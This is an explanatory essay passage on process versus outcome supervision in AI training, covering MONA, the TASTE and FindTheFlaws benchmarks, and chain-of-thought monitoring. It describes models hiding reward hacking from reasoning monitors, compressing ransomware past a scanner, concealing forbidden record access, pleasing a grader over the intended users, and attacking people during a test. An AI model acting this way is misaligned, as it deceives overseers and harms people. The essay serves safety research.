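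In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a similar complaint about the whole field. Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major open problems. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, they regard solving problems as a tool and a proxy for reaching conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution usually brought new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. The signatories fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which such ideas develop.

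Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the objections to look weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have always changed. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups already takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Teams of mathematicians could work out what an AI system's proofs mean, as they do with difficult human proofs.

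The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can safely wait to understand a method until after a model has used it. Experts learned to appreciate Move 37 after the game. If mathematicians can usually do the same, requiring a model to use only methods that people can foresee would delay results for little benefit. The medallists would reply that a flood of solutions leaves people without the time or motive to understand them.

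### When the limit is worth having

Limiting a model to methods that its judges expect to work is purely a disadvantage when the outcome measure captures everything the trainer wants and trying a strange method does no harm. Go meets both conditions. So does searching for a proof of a correctly translated statement, if the trainer only wants to know whether the statement is true. A trainer who also wants an explanation has a reason to judge the steps for clarity, but still doesn't need anyone to predict which steps will work.

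The limit is useful when the outcome measure might be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if a model scores well with a strategy nobody understands, it may have found something people had missed, or it may have reached an unfamiliar situation in which the measure is wrong. People can't always tell which. Suppose an unfamiliar strategy has a value of 10 if it is good and −1,000 if it only scores well. Allowing such strategies then does more good than harm on average only if fewer than about 1% of them are bad.

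Farquhar and colleagues imagine a model that developers are training to make money on a computer. It discovers that it can send people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay, but a program that scans outgoing code detects the ransomware. If the developers then use the scanner's verdicts in ordinary training, the model may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. MONA gives the model no reason to learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't make the step look more useful to a judge. With MONA, the developers would miss some profitable strategies whose value judges can't see in advance, but they would also avoid rewarding a crime that nobody had noticed.

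A trainer can make different choices for different parts of a job. A drug company could let a model search freely for a proof about a molecule's geometry, as long as Lean checks the proof and a chemist checks the statement being proved. It could still require a chemist's approval before the same model orders ingredients or gives anyone a dose.

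## What step labels add to oversight

A chemist who approves a model's orders is useful only if they can tell safe orders from dangerous ones, and anyone who supervises a model by judging its steps needs the same kind of judgment. Supporters of step labels make four main claims about how the labels help with oversight. Counting final results can provide very little of the help they describe.

| Claim | Outcome-derived label | Independent label |
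|---|---|---|
| Exposes errors that right answers hide | only errors that lower the chance of success | yes, if the judge notices the error |
| Avoids rewarding a model for gaming the outcome measure | no | yes, if the judge isn't fooled and later rewards don't outweigh the judgment |
| Produces reasoning that people endorse | only if people endorse whatever works | yes, for the written reasoning |
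| Works where nobody can check the outcome | no | yes, if someone can judge the steps |

Rollouts would probably expose the baker's false line "4 × 15 = 50", unless the policy always redid the multiplication. They don't help when the outcome measure itself is flawed. Gaming returned for this reason in MONA's loan task when the approval came from rollouts.

OpenAI made the claim about endorsement and also expected a "human-approved process" to make reasoning easier to interpret. It added that safer methods can in some cases reduce performance, an effect known as an alignment tax, but that this one improved performance in mathematics. Outcome-derived labels might provide the same improvement, but no person would have approved the steps. Even an independent label covers only what the model writes, and Yu and colleagues found that the answers of some small models barely depended on their written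 reasoning.

A trainer could apply a process reward model trained on rollouts from mathematics to tasks whose outcomes nobody can check, such as thirty-year forecasts, but would have no way of knowing whether the model's scores meant anything on those tasks.

The oversight case therefore rests almost entirely on independent labels, and every "yes" in the last column depends on a judge.

### Judging research before anyone does it

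Ought included AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, among the tasks where outcome data is expensive or impossible to collect. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, a closely related task, before anyone carries them out.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. A model gets a pair right if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher.

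| Judge | Pairs judged | Agreement with the researcher's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Other researchers | same question, before discussion, any confidence | 53% |
| Other researchers | same question, after discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
| Other researchers | benchmark pairs | 77% (estimated) |
| Claude Fable 5, the best model | benchmark pairs | 60% |

No other model did clearly better than guessing. If the errors were random, a label that is right 60% of the time would carry about 0.03 bits of information about the researcher's choice, compared with 0.22 bits for one that is right 77% of the time. A trainer would need seven or eight times as many of the less accurate labels to learn as much.

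Collecting more labels doesn't correct errors that all point the same way, and Baig and colleagues found some. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model assigned to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Training a policy for such a judge's approval would reward it for echoing the question instead of improving the research.

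The human figure of 77% is also inflated, because the benchmark keeps only pairs that a researcher found easy to rank. On ordinary pairs, before any discussion, researchers agreed with each other hardly more often than chance. A trainer who wants a label on every step of every project can't discard the hard cases. The recorded discussions suggest that only some of this disagreement can be resolved. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can correct. In another 23% the researchers had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, so there may be no correct label in those cases.

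A LessWrong commenter objected that *TASTE* gave neither side a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The objection has some merit, since Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. But of five models, only Fable 5 improved with longer reasoning both at comparing pairs and at scoring proposals one at a time. With 92 pairs, a score has a standard error of about five points, so small differences between models mean little.

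The benchmark also measures agreement with the researchers, not whether the research would have succeeded. A model that judged proposals better than the researchers did would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

Anthropic avoided this difficulty in another project, in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce known alignment failures. It used an objective benchmark to test whether each method worked, partly because human judges can miss an automated researcher's errors on tasks that are hard to supervise. This was a sensible precaution, but it restricts the agents to problems with measurable outcomes, and Ought wanted step labels for problems without them.

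### Finding flaws outside mathematics

Judging a plan is harder than checking a line of argument, so *TASTE* may be too hard a test of step labels in general. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested something closer to validity. They collected long answers and arguments in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and the artificial language Lojban, and had experts identify the errors. They asked five models from late 2024 and early 2025 whether each piece of reasoning was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it.

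Detecting that a solution contains an error and identifying that error are different abilities. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the leading models at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the first error. A model with this weakness can reject a whole solution but can't reliably label its steps.

People also found the work hard. On medical questions chosen because GPT-4 usually got them wrong, a clinician correctly judged the model's answer 58% of the time, and named the same problem as the reference clinician in 34% of the flawed answers. Almost all the models did better. On Lojban, however, experts did far better than every model. In arguments about surgery, at least one of two doctors objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598 of them.

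The programming results bear most directly on errors that right answers hide. An earlier version of GPT-4 had written explanations of why a program was correct or contained a bug. Even among explanations that reached the right verdict, annotators found problems in 323 of 648. Recchia and colleagues then measured how often another expert could name the problem the annotators had found:

| Flawed explanation | Experts who named the same problem |
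|---|---|
| Wrong verdict on the program | 60% |
| Right verdict on the program | 26% |

The models' scores fell as well. Running the program on test cases would expose many of the wrong verdicts. When the verdict is right and the reasoning is bad, only an independent label can reveal the problem, and the experts agreed least on these cases. Part of the drop may come from ambiguity, since one explanation can have several faults and two experts may pick different ones. That would still be a problem for a trainer who needs consistent labels.

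Independent labels can still be useful. Today's models are much better at checking mathematics than those of early 2025, and they have probably improved in medicine and law. But a label's independence from outcomes is not evidence of its accuracy, and without outcomes, a trainer has fewer ways to discover that the judge is wrong.

### What a model writes and what it does

A judge's mistakes do more damage in training, because training reinforces whatever behaviour the judge overrates. Training can also teach a model to hide behaviour that the judge would mark down.

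Suppose the hospital's model is right 85% of the time if it opens billing records and 80% if it doesn't. One trainer reads the model's reasoning and deducts 0.1 whenever it mentions opening the records. Another deducts 0.1 whenever the computer's access log shows that the model opened them.

| What the model does | Score with a penalty for mentioning the records | Score with a penalty for opening them |
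|---|---|---|
| Opens the records and says so | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Opens the records and says nothing | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Leaves the records closed | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the first penalty, the best policy is to open the records and not mention it. Raising the penalty wouldn't help, because a model that doesn't mention opening them is never penalized. With the second penalty, the best policy is to obey the rule.

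Google observed something like the first case by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
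| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, there would be 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the penalty was working well.

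In a comparable run after Google had stopped the penalty from reaching the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking, though it comes from one small run.

Training on labels for written work doesn't always encourage this kind of concealment. The text of a proof is the work itself, so if a model deletes an unjustified line, the proof still has a gap that a competent judge can find. But a model can delete a sentence about its own conduct without changing that conduct. Validity labels on a proof are therefore safer to train on than labels on a model's account of what it intends to do.

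### Siding with the grader

A log of the model's actions removes one way of deceiving the judge, but a model can still learn to satisfy the judge instead of the people the judge represents. Suppose a hospital hires a contractor to rate its model's steps, and the contractor prefers long explanations while the doctors prefer short ones. Training may teach the model to detect this difference and write the long explanations the contractor prefers.

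This weakens the claim that step labels produce reasoning people endorse. The labels would be independent of outcomes and the contractor would sincerely approve of the reasoning, but the doctors wouldn't get what they wanted.

Adding separate judges for validity, permission and clarity might not solve this. A model that worked out what each judge rewards would do well with all of them, whereas one that had learned a single rule would do well only where it applied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common.

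### Inspecting a model without training on the judgments

A developer could avoid much of this by using step judgments only to inspect a model, never to reward or penalize it.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues for a strict version of this. He says a developer should train only on the final output, and never on the methods used to work out what the model is doing, because training on them teaches the model to defeat them. There is evidence that reasoning is worth protecting from this kind of training. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o, given suitable instructions, was very effective at spotting reward hacking by reading a more advanced model's reasoning during that model's training. The advanced model often wrote out its plan to subvert the task.

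Inspection also demands less of the judge. A trainer may need millions of labels, while an inspector can pick a few hundred runs and have several people discuss them, and discussion helped in *TASTE*. If careful reviewers sample 200 runs at random and find no violations, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%, provided they would have recognised a violation. An inspector's blind spots will hide some bad runs, but training doesn't push the model towards them.

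But if a trainer only inspects, the outcome measure still rewards whatever it rewarded before. A hospital that discovers its model opening billing records has to respond, for example by blocking access, changing the reward or discarding the model. Any of these responses puts some pressure on the model to look good to the inspector, though the pressure can be small. Choosing the cleanest of eight trained models applies at most three bits of selection, far less than a penalty could apply over a million training runs. Blocking access to the records is better, because it removes the opportunity to open them without rewarding the model for hiding what it does.

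Training on outputs alone, as Mowshowitz recommends, can still make the reasoning he wants to protect less informative. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments that penalised models only for their final output. Models penalised for admitting a certain form of cheating in that output also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, even though it was relevant to the task.

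Developers also find the rule hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents give a misleading picture of how well current models behave, and that later models could partly inherit the disguised reasoning if developers start their training with it. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on reading the model's reasoning, so preserving it was not a top priority. The same mistake would be more serious for a developer whose safety case did depend on reading that reasoning.

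Reasoning can also be too long for a person to review. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research discusses a test in which an Anthropic model produced roughly 100 million tokens of reasoning in a single attempt, which would take one person more than two working years to read at an ordinary speed. The model became fixated on two real people unrelated to the test and spent the rest of the run attacking them through the software supply chain. A reviewer who sampled a few pages might have missed the point where it went wrong, so at this scale another model has to do most of the reading, which introduces all the weaknesses of model judges.

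Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning reveals. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and nobody knew this when it came out because a test for it didn't exist yet. An inspector could have trusted its reasoning too much without any sign that something was wrong.

The case for inspection is strongest for a model's private reasoning about its plans, where concealment is easy and the text has little value once the model has learned to tidy it. Training on step labels is easier to defend when the model can't improve the labeled step by leaving out a sentence, as with a line in a proof or an entry in an access log. This division gives up part of the claim about endorsement, since nobody would train the model's private reasoning to be acceptable. It keeps more of the claim about exposing hidden errors, which requires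 only an honest record and a competent reader.

Some conduct is neither logged nor honestly described in the model's output, such as the hidden use of nationality in MONA's loan task. Farquhar and colleagues tested for it by changing the nationality in each application. An inspector can do the same without trusting anything the model writes, but has to suspect nationality first.
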